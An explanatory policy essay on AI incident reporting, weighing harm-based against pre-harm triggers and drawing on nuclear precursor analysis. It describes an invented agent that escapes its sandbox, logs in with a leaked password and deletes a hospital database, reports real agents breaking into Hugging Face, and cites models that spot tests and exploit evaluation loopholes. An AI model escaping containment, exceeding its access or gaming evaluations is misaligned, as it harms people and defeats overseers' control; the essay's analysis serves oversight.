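# Reporting AI failures before anyone is harmed: the argument from catastrophic risk

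## Incident reporting duties and the events that set them off

A mandatory incident reporting duty legally requires a company to tell a public authority when something of a specified kind goes wrong with its products or operations. Airlines, hospitals and medical device makers already have such duties, which are newer for AI companies. The European Union's AI Act requires AI providers to report "serious incidents", and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report "critical safety incidents". These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, such as a death, an injury or property damage. Some people who work on AI risk think the duty should begin earlier, when something has gone wrong but nobody has been harmed yet.

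### The parts of a duty

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power and pesticides, and groups the design choices into seven categories. For a mandatory duty, the main choices are who must report, to whom, about what, how quickly and for what purpose.

California's law requires frontier developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. The statutory text on the legal site Counsel Stack requires the report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel. The attorney general can impose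 civil penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how reporting deadlines differ between jurisdictions. A California developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The EU allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other reportable harms.

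The event or condition that obliges the company to file is the trigger, and the rest of the duty hangs on it. A deadline is a clock that the trigger starts. California's 24-hour rule speeds up a report about an event that already qualifies, but it adds no new class of events to the list, so a legislature could cut every deadline to an hour and still hear nothing about a failure that falls short of the trigger. (Some duties have no trigger at all and run on the calendar. Cal OES, as the Californian agency calls itself, also receives periodic summaries of companies' own assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally.)

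Where a government should set the reporting trigger depends partly on why it wants the reports. If the aim is emergency response, the authority needs to hear quickly and can accept an incomplete report. Wei and Heim suggest that a company send a first notice soon after discovering a severe AI incident, which it can later amend with details and the results of its investigation.

If the aim is learning, the authority wants many frank reports, including reports of events that caused no harm. The usual model in this field is American aviation's voluntary scheme, in which pilots and other staff send reports to NASA. NASA does not regulate airlines, and the agency that does mostly cannot use the reports to punish people. According to Wei and Heim, the scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. It is not easy to copy, though, and a version for the railways attracted 23 of about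 800 companies.

Reporting can also serve accountability, by making a company answer for what it did and making others more careful. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that when states made firms report data breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. But a company that expects to be fined for what it discloses has an incentive to disclose little, and systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare.

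A trigger that requires harm fits most naturally with accountability, because without harm nobody has an injury to answer for. It is less suited to learning. In one hospital study, 82% of the safety incidents that staff reported had caused no harm and fewer than 1% had caused major harm, so requiring harm would have excluded most of the evidence. An emergency service would also want to hear about an incident while it could still prevent the harm. Wei and Heim found that mandatory duties generally apply to severe harm, while near misses tend to be reported through voluntary schemes. The AI laws follow a pattern common in other industries.

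### Harm, hazard, near miss, precursor

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, divide events according to whether harm has occurred. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

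- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard has the same wording with one change. The event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

Harm in this sense includes psychological injury, damage to reputation and an organisation's financial losses. A hazard can be an event or a standing condition, such as a flaw in a system's design. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide which incidents and hazards its rules should cover.

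A near miss is an event that would have caused harm but for chance, a safeguard or somebody's intervention. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failure reports, classifies them as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. If a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, the event is an incident under the database's definition but a hazard under the OECD's. A law that covers "AI incidents" may therefore include or exclude near misses, depending on which definition it follows.

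The database's editors count an event as near harm only when something independent of the system prevented the injury. They would include a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because its built-in safeguard worked.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) uses the engineering term "precursor" for the conditions, events and sequences that lead up to an accident. *Understanding Accident Precursors*, a paper in the same collection, describes a precursor as having "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of something worse. The useful concept for reporting is the precursor event, which completes part of a known or plausible path to a serious accident. A precursor event can be a long way from hurting anyone, whereas only luck or a last defence separates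 a near miss from harm.

### One failure, stage by stage

An invented case can illustrate these differences, although a real break-in happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. In the invented case, an AI company is testing an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own using software tools. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that is supposed to have no route to the internet, but an engineer has left one open by setting a network rule wrongly. Nothing happens for a week. Then the agent finds the route while looking for a software package it needs, and uses it. It reaches the server of a firm that keeps medication records for hospitals and logs in with a password that someone had leaked online. It deletes a database to make room for its own files. Hospital staff spend the night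 without their records, and two patients receive the wrong dose and fall seriously ill.

| Stage | In the example | Kind of event | Trigger it would meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness present | The network rule is wrong | Hazard | A pre-harm trigger that covers dangerous conditions |
| Boundary crossed | The agent leaves the sandbox | Hazard and precursor event | A pre-harm trigger that covers escape or loss of control |
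| Outside system entered | The agent logs in to the records firm's server | Precursor event; a near miss if someone stops it just before the deletion | A pre-harm trigger that covers unauthorised access |
| Damage done | The database is gone | Incident | A harm-based trigger that counts property or infrastructure, if the damage is serious enough |
| People hurt | Two patients fall ill | Serious incident | A harm-based trigger that requires death or injury |

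A trigger at the first stage would give the earliest warning, but the company may not know about the faulty network rule. Wei and Heim point out that a weakness that has not yet harmed or nearly harmed anyone is found only if somebody looks for it, for instance by testing the system or deliberately attacking it. They also distinguish a hazard from what they call a situation, which is a hazard in a setting where it can do damage. A capable agent would be a hazard on a machine with no network, and would become a situation if it were placed behind a faulty network rule.

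At the second stage the company has a reasonably definite event to report, but whether it must report it depends largely on how the law describes the event. Loss of control means that an AI system is acting outside the limits its developer or user set, in a way they cannot promptly stop. If staff notice an escape within a minute and shut the agent down, a duty to report any escape applies, but a duty to report loss of control probably does not.

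Suppose instead that the story stops at the third stage. In one version, the sandbox's monitor detects the strange traffic and cuts the connection just before the deletion. In another, a technician at the records firm happens to be working late, sees an unfamiliar login and locks the account. Under the database's rule, the second version counts as near harm and the first usually does not. A regulator would learn from either version that the network rule was faulty and that the agent would use a leaked password.

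At the third stage, it also becomes less clear whether harm has occurred. The OECD counts an organisation's financial losses as harm to property. The records firm will have to pay someone to find out what the intruder did, and on a strict reading that cost may already make the hazard an incident, even though the agent hasn't deleted anything yet.

Harm-based triggers are spread over the last two stages. The EU's definition includes serious harm to property, so the deletion might qualify on its own, though it might not if the firm restores the database from a backup by morning. In California, the same event would generally have to injure or kill someone, or do damage on a far larger scale. California also requires a report when a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The agent in the example deceived nobody, so its developer's duty to report would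 begin only when the two patients were harmed.

Little of this would otherwise reach the public before the damage was done. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system in which language models sort each day's news into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. This works for hazards that journalists hear about, but not for a wrong network rule in a company's test environment or an escape that the company contains and keeps to itself.

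### Catastrophic and irreversible

The case for earlier reporting relies partly on the word "catastrophic", which describes the size of a loss. An analysis written for the California State Assembly put the threshold in the state's bill at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The laws in California, New York and Illinois also count serious injuries, and they require the loss to come from a single incident of certain kinds. In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), one of those kinds is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

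The OECD measures size differently. Under Perset and Aranda's definition, an AI disaster disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The same loss could therefore be a disaster in a small country but not in a large one.

In arguments about AI, "irreversible" usually means that no later action by a company or a government can restore the earlier state of affairs or stop the cause from doing further damage. This is broader than the sense in which every death is irreversible. The size of a harm is a poor guide to whether it is irreversible. If a faulty agent took down a payments network for three days and cost businesses $2 billion, the failure would be catastrophic under the state laws, but it would also be recoverable. Engineers could restore the system, insurers and courts could settle who pays, and the legislature could change the rules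 before the next failure.

When someone copies the weights of a frontier model (the file of numbers that training produces and the model needs to run), there may be no injuries and almost no measurable loss that day. The company still has its own copy, and its service continues as normal. But nobody can recall the stolen copy, and whoever holds it can duplicate it, remove its safeguards and run it where no regulator can reach. In California, the theft by itself becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

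The worst outcomes would be both serious and irreversible, such as an AI system that kills a great many people and that nobody can switch off. The OECD's definition of a serious incident requires irreversibility only for disruption of critical infrastructure, which must be "serious and irreversible". For deaths, rights and property, it requires only seriousness.

The National Academy of Engineering warned that significant events go unreported when the reporting threshold is too high, especially events nobody had anticipated. A threshold that is too low can overwhelm the system with false alarms and lead people to think it has little value. Supporters of pre-harm triggers for AI argue that if only injuries must be reported, the first report may come when the damage is already catastrophic or beyond repair. Opponents reply that most escapes and weaknesses cause no harm, that it is very hard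 to define such events precisely enough for a law to be enforced, and that the burden of reporting would outweigh its benefits.

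## The argument from timing, step by step

The argument for pre-harm triggers from catastrophic risk is about the order in which things happen. It has five premises:

1. Under a harm-based duty, the first report comes only after the first harm.
2. The first harm may be catastrophic or irreversible.
3. Precursor events that somebody could detect come before it.
4. The developer sees those events and the government does not.
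5. A report would let someone act in time.

The conclusion is that a government that wants to prevent the worst AI accidents should make companies report before anyone gets hurt.

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the definition of a harm-based trigger. The other premises are empirical, and any of them could be false for a given kind of failure. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement that preventing the harm is worth the burden reporting places on companies and officials.

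In this argument, "the first harm" has to mean the first harm from a new kind of failure, because the first harm from AI in general happened years ago. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million scam and the planning of attacks with explosives, both of which involved general-purpose models. Regulators learned nothing from either case about agents that escape from a sandbox, and they could have thousands of reports about voice-cloning fraud and still know nothing about such escapes.

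### What happens if a premise fails

The AI laws require reports of some failures that have harmed no one, as California's rule on deceptive models shows. If such exceptions to the harm requirement caught the failures that matter, premise 1 would have no target, and governments could simply enforce the laws they have. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the exceptions are too narrow. California's law did not cover it, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The break-in was reportable in the EU, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, warns that future incidents may not be.

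Nobody knows how bad the first harm from a new kind of AI failure would be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found that some experts expected society-wide harm within months, while others thought it was decades away. The failures have since become less hypothetical. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cites models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and got into external databases without permission. These cases are good evidence that models can do such things, but they tell us less about how much damage the first harmful case would do.

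If first harms are usually small and repairable, a duty to report only after harm works roughly as it does for kitchen appliances. Someone gets hurt, the authority hears about it, and the manufacturer changes the design. Pre-harm reports would still prevent some injuries, but the argument for them would lose its urgency. That urgency therefore depends largely on whether a smaller AI disaster would come before a catastrophic one, and whether people would heed it.

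Premise 3 fails if a serious accident can arrive without any warning that people could recognise. Neither a pre-harm trigger nor a harm-based one would then produce a report before the accident, and governments would have to rely on prevention, such as testing models before release. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This makes it more valuable to catch failures later, but it also means that people may not recognise a precursor event during testing. Regulators in other dangerous fields do consider precursors worth reporting. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, shows that American reporting systems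 for nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biological research include near misses or "precursory harms". Accident research would have to establish how well such events predict disasters.

The claim that governments know too little about AI failures has some support. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes an advocate of mandatory reporting who said that the government typically learns about AI failures from the media. Her proposal would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but would leave the reporting of near misses voluntary. So one can accept this part of the argument and still reject a general requirement to report failures before they cause harm.

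The claim that developers see the precursors is less certain. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the July break-in, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A reporting duty would have revealed these incidents if the firms knew about them and kept quiet, but if the firms had never noticed them, it would have produced no reports unless the law also required firms to look.

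Automated monitoring catches only part of what goes wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also found that AI has no widely adopted system for watching for near misses, and that the signs of an incident may be scattered across a developer, a cloud provider and the companies that build products on the model. A developer may see nothing when people run a downloaded model on their own machines. Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. For failures like that, a government would need reports from users or security researchers.

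Premise 5 can mean that a report might allow someone to stop a failure already under way, or that it might allow people to fix the weakness before the next failure. Ortega proposes a system meant to do both. A company would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and require every relevant company to improve its safeguards. Stopping a failure under way is harder, because an agent that escapes and does serious damage in an afternoon will have done it before the 24-hour deadline.

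There is more time to fix the weakness, but somebody has to find out what went wrong. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the American state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a company must keep. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, concluded from a 2025 roundtable in Athens that the capacity to respond to serious AI incidents "exists on paper only". If that is right, early reports would mostly leave a government better informed about a disaster it still could not prevent.

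The four empirical premises also have to hold for the same failures. The failures most likely to be catastrophic may give no visible warning, and failures that do give one may be easy for a company to handle by itself.

### Older arguments behind the premises

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) is a well-known philosophical source for the idea that some disasters are too large to learn from. It defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. People learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and chemical accidents by trial and error, since each disaster left survivors who could do better next time. An existential disaster would leave nobody able to do that. Bostrom therefore called the reactive approach ("see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience") unworkable,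 and argued for foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention in advance.

Bostrom also explains what "may be catastrophic" can reasonably mean when no catastrophe has ever happened. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because decision-makers have to go by the best estimate they have at the time.

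This argument covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because trial and error fails completely only when nobody could recover from the error. Bostrom lists Bhopal and Chernobyl among the disasters from which people have learned by trial and error, and both were bad enough to pass California's threshold for a catastrophe. For most accidents that would count as catastrophic under the state laws, the case for pre-harm reporting therefore rests on the terrible harm people would suffer before learning from them. The need for foresight also doesn't show that incident reports can provide it. In a way, a pre-harm trigger is an attempt to continue trial and error by learning from smaller errors.

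Economists have a more exact account of why irreversibility matters. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a decision to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much the wilderness is worth and nobody can restore it afterwards. In an invented example, a dam is worth 10 if a planner builds it today and 9 if the planner waits until next year. The valley it would flood is worth either 4 or 14, with even odds, and a survey will show which by next year. A planner who ignores the survey compares 10 with the valley's average value of 9, and builds. A planner who waits will keep the valley if it is worth 14 and build the dam if the valley is worth 4, for an average of 11.5, so waiting is better even for a planner who does not mind risk.

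Without the survey, waiting would be worth only 9, so the survey adds 2.5, which economists call the quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, describes it as the value of learning if the land stays wild. The net value of preserving the land is lower in the example, at 1.5, because the planner who waits gives up a year of the dam.

In the AI case, the dam corresponds to a step that a company cannot take back, such as publishing a model's weights, and the survey corresponds to incident reports. In its account of the method, the OECD stresses that there must be an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. So the theory gives most support to early reporting where somebody can still delay the step, and less where the reports go to a regulator who cannot delay anything.

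Irreversibility can also count against regulation. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, as when people buy equipment that has only one use. A reporting system that a legislature sets up, staffs and never revisits would impose costs of that kind. The theory therefore favours rules that a government can change cheaply.

If lawsuits make an AI company pay for the harm it causes, it already has a reason to be careful, and one might ask why it should also have to report failures to the government before anyone is harmed. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that affect the choice between liability and regulation: differences in knowledge about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and administrative costs.

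A company's ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $20 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent five times that much in expected damage. It would also have little reason to buy full insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. After an existential disaster, there would be no court in which to sue the company.

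This argument works better for the largest disasters than for the statutory ones, because the biggest AI developers could pay for a $1 billion accident many times over. A developer also usually understands its own model better than an agency does, which is a reason to let the developer make the decisions and pay for its mistakes. A reporting duty answers this objection fairly well, because it leaves the decisions with the developer and gives the agency some of the knowledge it lacks.

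### The evidence dilemma

None of these arguments settles how much evidence a government should wait for. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bommasani and colleagues took the idea from an earlier edition of the international report, and Ziosi uses it to explain the purpose of California's law. They propose that governments adopt policies that produce evidence, including incident reporting, and use that evidence to decide what else to do.

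A duty to report only harmful failures produces this evidence only after people have been hurt. That is tolerable when the harms are small and frequent, since a few dozen reports may be enough to reveal a pattern. When the harm is rare and enormous, the government would not get the conclusive data it is waiting for until the catastrophe had happened.

Bommasani and colleagues accept part of this. They argue that policy can rest on modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as on observed harm, and note that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. For incident reporting, however, they recommend starting with a narrow set of harms, because criteria that were too broad in other fields have made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones. The agency would then review the reports periodically and widen the criteria if necessary.

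This order makes sense for harms that leave time to learn. It is harder to defend for a failure that would first be reported as a disaster, because until then reviewers would find no reason in the reports to widen the scope of reporting. They would have to look at other evidence, such as leaks, security research and companies' voluntary disclosures.

### A model with illustrative numbers

A simple model can show how much early reporting might help. Imagine a series of precursor events of one kind, such as agents escaping from test environments. Four probabilities describe what can happen:

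- p is the chance that a precursor turns into harm.
- q is the chance that a first harm is catastrophic.
- d is the chance that the company notices and reports a precursor that did no harm.
- e is the chance that a report leads to a lasting fix, after which this kind of failure stops.

The values below are only illustrations, and nobody has measured them for AI.

A precursor causes harm with probability p. With probability (1 − p)de, it does no harm, the company reports it and somebody fixes the problem for good. Otherwise nothing changes, and the series continues with the next precursor. Since only a harm or a fix can end the series, the chance that the fix comes before any harm is

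(1 − p)de / (p + (1 − p)de)

Suppose that one precursor in 50 causes harm (p = 0.02), the company reports half of the harmless ones (d = 0.5), and one report in ten leads to a lasting fix (e = 0.1). The chance of a fix at each precursor is then 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.049. The combined chance of a harm or a fix is 0.02 + 0.049, or 0.069, so the chance that a fix comes before a harm is 0.049 / 0.069, or about 71%.

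Under a harm-based duty with the same values, the series continues until somebody gets hurt. On average that takes 50 precursors, and the authority hears nothing about the 49 that did no harm. If q = 0.1, there is a 10% chance that the first harm is a catastrophe. With early reports, a first harm happens only 29% of the time, so the chance that it happens and is a catastrophe falls to about 2.9%. Early reports lower the risk by making a first harm less likely, and do not change how severe it is if it happens.

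The result is very sensitive to e. If only one report in 100 leads to a lasting fix, the fix comes first only about 20% of the time, and the chance of a catastrophe is still about 8%. As a rough rule, the odds of getting the fix in first are de to p. With the other values unchanged, e must exceed about 4% before the fix is more likely than the harm to come first. More reports are not always better, because a law that doubled their number but halved the chance that officials would act on each one would leave these odds unchanged.

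If q = 0.001, the chance that the first harm is a catastrophe is 0.1% under the harm-based duty and about 0.03% with early reports. The proportional reduction is the same as before, but waiting for harm adds little risk, because the first harm is almost always an ordinary accident that people can learn from. Someone who thinks q is this low can accept the model and still conclude that pre-harm reporting is not worthwhile. That position would be harder to defend if the catastrophe were human extinction, because even a difference of 0.07 percentage points would then matter enormously.

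### Why a clean record proves little

If a company's agents have escaped many times and never hurt anyone, the company can cite this as some evidence of safety, but it is usually weaker evidence than it appears.

Suppose that each escape has the same chance r of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of n escapes without a disaster is then (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians often define the highest risk still reasonably compatible with a clean record as the value of r that would produce such a record only 5% of the time, which is called the 95% upper bound. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an r of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small r, the natural logarithm of 1 − r is about −r.

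After 100 escapes without a disaster, the upper bound is therefore about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. It would take about three million such escapes to show, with the same confidence, that the risk was below one in a million.

The same arithmetic applies to smaller harms. In the model, one precursor in 50 causes harm, so there is a 36% chance that 50 in a row cause none. A company with that record might well decide that escapes are harmless. Its upper bound on the risk would be about 6%, three times the true figure. The bound only shows how large a risk is still consistent with that record. It isn't evidence that escapes are dangerous, because a perfectly safe system would produce the same record.

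Outsiders are worse off, because under a harm-based duty they do not know n. If an authority has received no reports, there may have been ten escapes or ten thousand. The upper bound would be about 26% for ten escapes (3/n is slightly too high when n is small) and 0.03% for ten thousand. Pre-harm reports would give the authority n. Even a long run of dull reports would be useful, as evidence that the risk was low and perhaps that the government could narrow the trigger.

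### Weak points of the model

The model holds p constant, but a more capable agent can probably do more damage once it has escaped. If p rises from 0.02 to 0.1 and the other values stay the same, the chance that the fix comes first drops from 71% to 31%. A rising p also weakens the evidence from a clean record, because the 3/n rule assumes that future trials carry the same risk as past ones. A thousand harmless escapes by last year's models may reveal little about next year's. (Better defences could push p down instead, and the model does not predict which effect would be larger.)

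Precursor events are not independent either. Copies of the same model share the same flaws, so a hundred of them may fail in the same way at about the same time. The company would then have one opportunity to learn instead of a hundred, and it might come after the damage. Dependence also makes a clean record look like stronger evidence of safety than it is. If 1,000 harmless escapes involved only ten distinct situations, the effective n might be closer to ten, and the upper bound closer to 26% than to 0.3%.

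The comparison also overstates the benefit of early reporting, because it assumes that nobody fixes anything until the government hears about it, and companies do repair problems they find. Suppose the developer has a 5% chance of making a lasting fix on its own after each harmless precursor. The chance that the first harm is a catastrophe would then be 2.9% under the harm-based duty instead of 10%, and early reports would lower it to about 1.7%. The benefit of early reporting shrinks from seven percentage points to about one. A report would then be useful mostly outside the company that files it, because a private repair does nothing for other developers with the same weakness.

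Finally, a fix that works for one model may fail for the next. Suppose each new generation of models brings the problem back, and whether the fix or the harm comes first is again decided by the original values. The chance that the fix comes first three times in a row is 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or about 36%. The chance that a first harm has happened by then and was a catastrophe is back up to 6.4%, and over many generations it approaches the original 10%. In that case, early reports would only have postponed the harm. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, the delay could still be worthwhile if people used it to learn something that applied to later models.

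## How well precursor events predict disasters

The best evidence that pre-harm reports can be more than speculation comes from nuclear power. A common objection to such reports is that if an agent leaves its sandbox and damages nothing, the claim that it could have caused a catastrophe is only a guess, which is too weak a basis for a legal duty. But through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has since 1979 studied events that did no lasting damage and estimated how close each one came to damaging a reactor's core, where the fuel is.

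### How the NRC scores an event

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. Analysts use one when an event has disrupted a reactor's operation, such as an emergency shutdown or a loss of power from the grid. They estimate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that the event occurred. This is p in the earlier model, with core damage as the harm.

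The analysts use an event tree, a diagram that starts from the upset and branches at each defence depending on whether it works or fails. They assign a probability of 1 to the upset and to any equipment failure that came with it, because these happened. They give every other defence its usual probability of failing, even if it worked during the event.

In an invented example, a reactor loses its normal cooling water and a relief valve sticks open. Both events have happened, so each has a probability of 1. The core will overheat only if the operators fail to notice the open valve (say 1 chance in 20) and the emergency pumps fail (1 in 50). The score is 1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. A real model adds up the probabilities of many such paths.

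The other calculation covers equipment that was broken while nothing else went wrong. If a backup generator is broken for three months, and this raises the chance of core damage over those months from 2 in a million to 12 in a million, the event's score is the increase, 10 in a million.

An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000 it becomes a "significant precursor", and the NRC reports it to Congress. The precursor threshold can be higher for upsets, because it depends on how well the plant would cope with a complete loss of its normal cooling. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a transformer fire that shut down the Waterford reactor in March 2024 and cut off outside power to part of its safety equipment. The fire scored 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did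 not count as a precursor.

Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that federal rules already required plants to report any event that departed from the basis of their licence, and any failure or weakening of a safety function. The programme's analysts read those reports. A plant manager therefore reports that a pump failed, and the NRC estimates how near the plant came to disaster. The nuclear rules thus avoid the objection that companies would have to speculate about catastrophes to know whether to file.

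### What the scores have shown

Most reports turn out to be unimportant. For the programme's first study, which covered 1969 to 1979, analysts examined about 19,400 reports and found 169 precursors, fewer than one in a hundred. In 2024 they received 165 reports, discarded 141 at the first screening and ended the year with ten precursors. One of the ten came from an inspection finding for which the plant had filed no event report, so even this system depends on inspections. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute", but the NRC keeps resident inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe.

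The NRC lists 57 significant precursors since 1969. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama has the highest score, 4 in 10. It began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled one reactor's whole emergency cooling system. The most recent significant precursor is from 2002, and no event at a commercial plant met the criteria for the NRC report to Congress for fiscal 2025.

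Adding up the scores on the list gives a rough check on their accuracy, because the total is the number of core-damage accidents one would expect from events this serious. The 36 significant precursors before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 add up to about 0.96, and there was one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island itself, which the list leaves out because its core was damaged. The 21 precursors since then add up to about 0.11, and there have been no such accidents.

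This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it looks. One accident would also be an ordinary result if the true expected number were 0.2 or 3. Two events, Browns Ferry and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, account for 0.7 of the 0.96. The analysts also calculated all these scores after Three Mile Island, using failure rates from the same years of operation, so the match with history was not a forecast.

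The programme's staff acknowledge other limits. The simplified methods used until 1992 may have overstated the risk of some events, and the early screening rules missed others. The methods changed so often that Sattison advises against reading overall trends in risk from the reports. Even with the industry's detailed engineering models and near-complete reporting, analysts in 1990 scored 28 precursors but set aside 53 other potentially significant events as impractical to analyse or too poorly described.

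The risk is also spread very unevenly across precursors. Hunter counts 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years in the programme's history. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk, so a regulator who tracked only the number of precursors would mostly be counting events that together make up the other 35%.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

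On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve that fed water to one of the two steam generators that carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand, but coolant kept escaping, and within six minutes the remaining water had reached its boiling point at that pressure.

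The operators had no gauge that showed how much water was around the fuel. They went by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. Steam forming elsewhere pushed water into the tank, so the level rose to its maximum while the reactor was losing coolant. There appeared to be too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps. After about 25 minutes, one of them realised that the relief valve was open, then closed a second valve behind it. The reactor was nearly new and had been running at about 9% of full power, and the core was not damaged.

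In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, the shift supervisor during the event, attributes the error to training. Operators had learned to keep the pressurizer from filling up, but their training had not prepared them for a leak that made it fill.

Some people understood the danger at the time. Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed the reactor, investigated the event and wrote in November 1977 that operators needed clearer instructions about when to turn off the emergency pumps. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, a senior colleague, warned more strongly that at full power the same mistake could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Departments passed the memos back and forth, and the company never sent out the instructions. An engineer at another utility had separately questioned how operators would read the pressurizer level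 during a small leak. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed concerns about Davis-Besse for months before he got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners in March 1979, less than a week before the accident.

On 28 March 1979, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater while running at 97% power. The relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel went out because the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. No one shut the valve behind the relief valve for more than two hours, and by then much of the core could not be saved. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and investigators expected few if any health effects.

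Reports of the Davis-Besse event had reached the government but not the operators at Three Mile Island, who most needed them. The NRC had known about the event for 18 months. According to GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations, the agency had also known for some time about many of the deficiencies behind the accident but had not considered most of them important. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its other customers.

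Judging by the scores, a precursor programme would probably not have caught this even if it had started two years earlier. Analysts eventually scored the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000, the lowest score that counts as significant. Of the 35 other significant precursors before Three Mile Island, 29 scored higher. An official working through the list from highest risk to lowest would have reached Davis-Besse near the end.

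The event was valuable because it showed that a misleading gauge could lead trained people to switch off the equipment protecting the core. A probability could not convey that, so somebody had to read the account closely, as Kelly and Dunn did. The lesson reached control rooms after the accident. When a relief valve stuck open at Crystal River in Florida in February 1980, most of the relevant instruments were dead or unreliable, and the operator kept the emergency pumps running.

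### Whether small accidents resemble large ones

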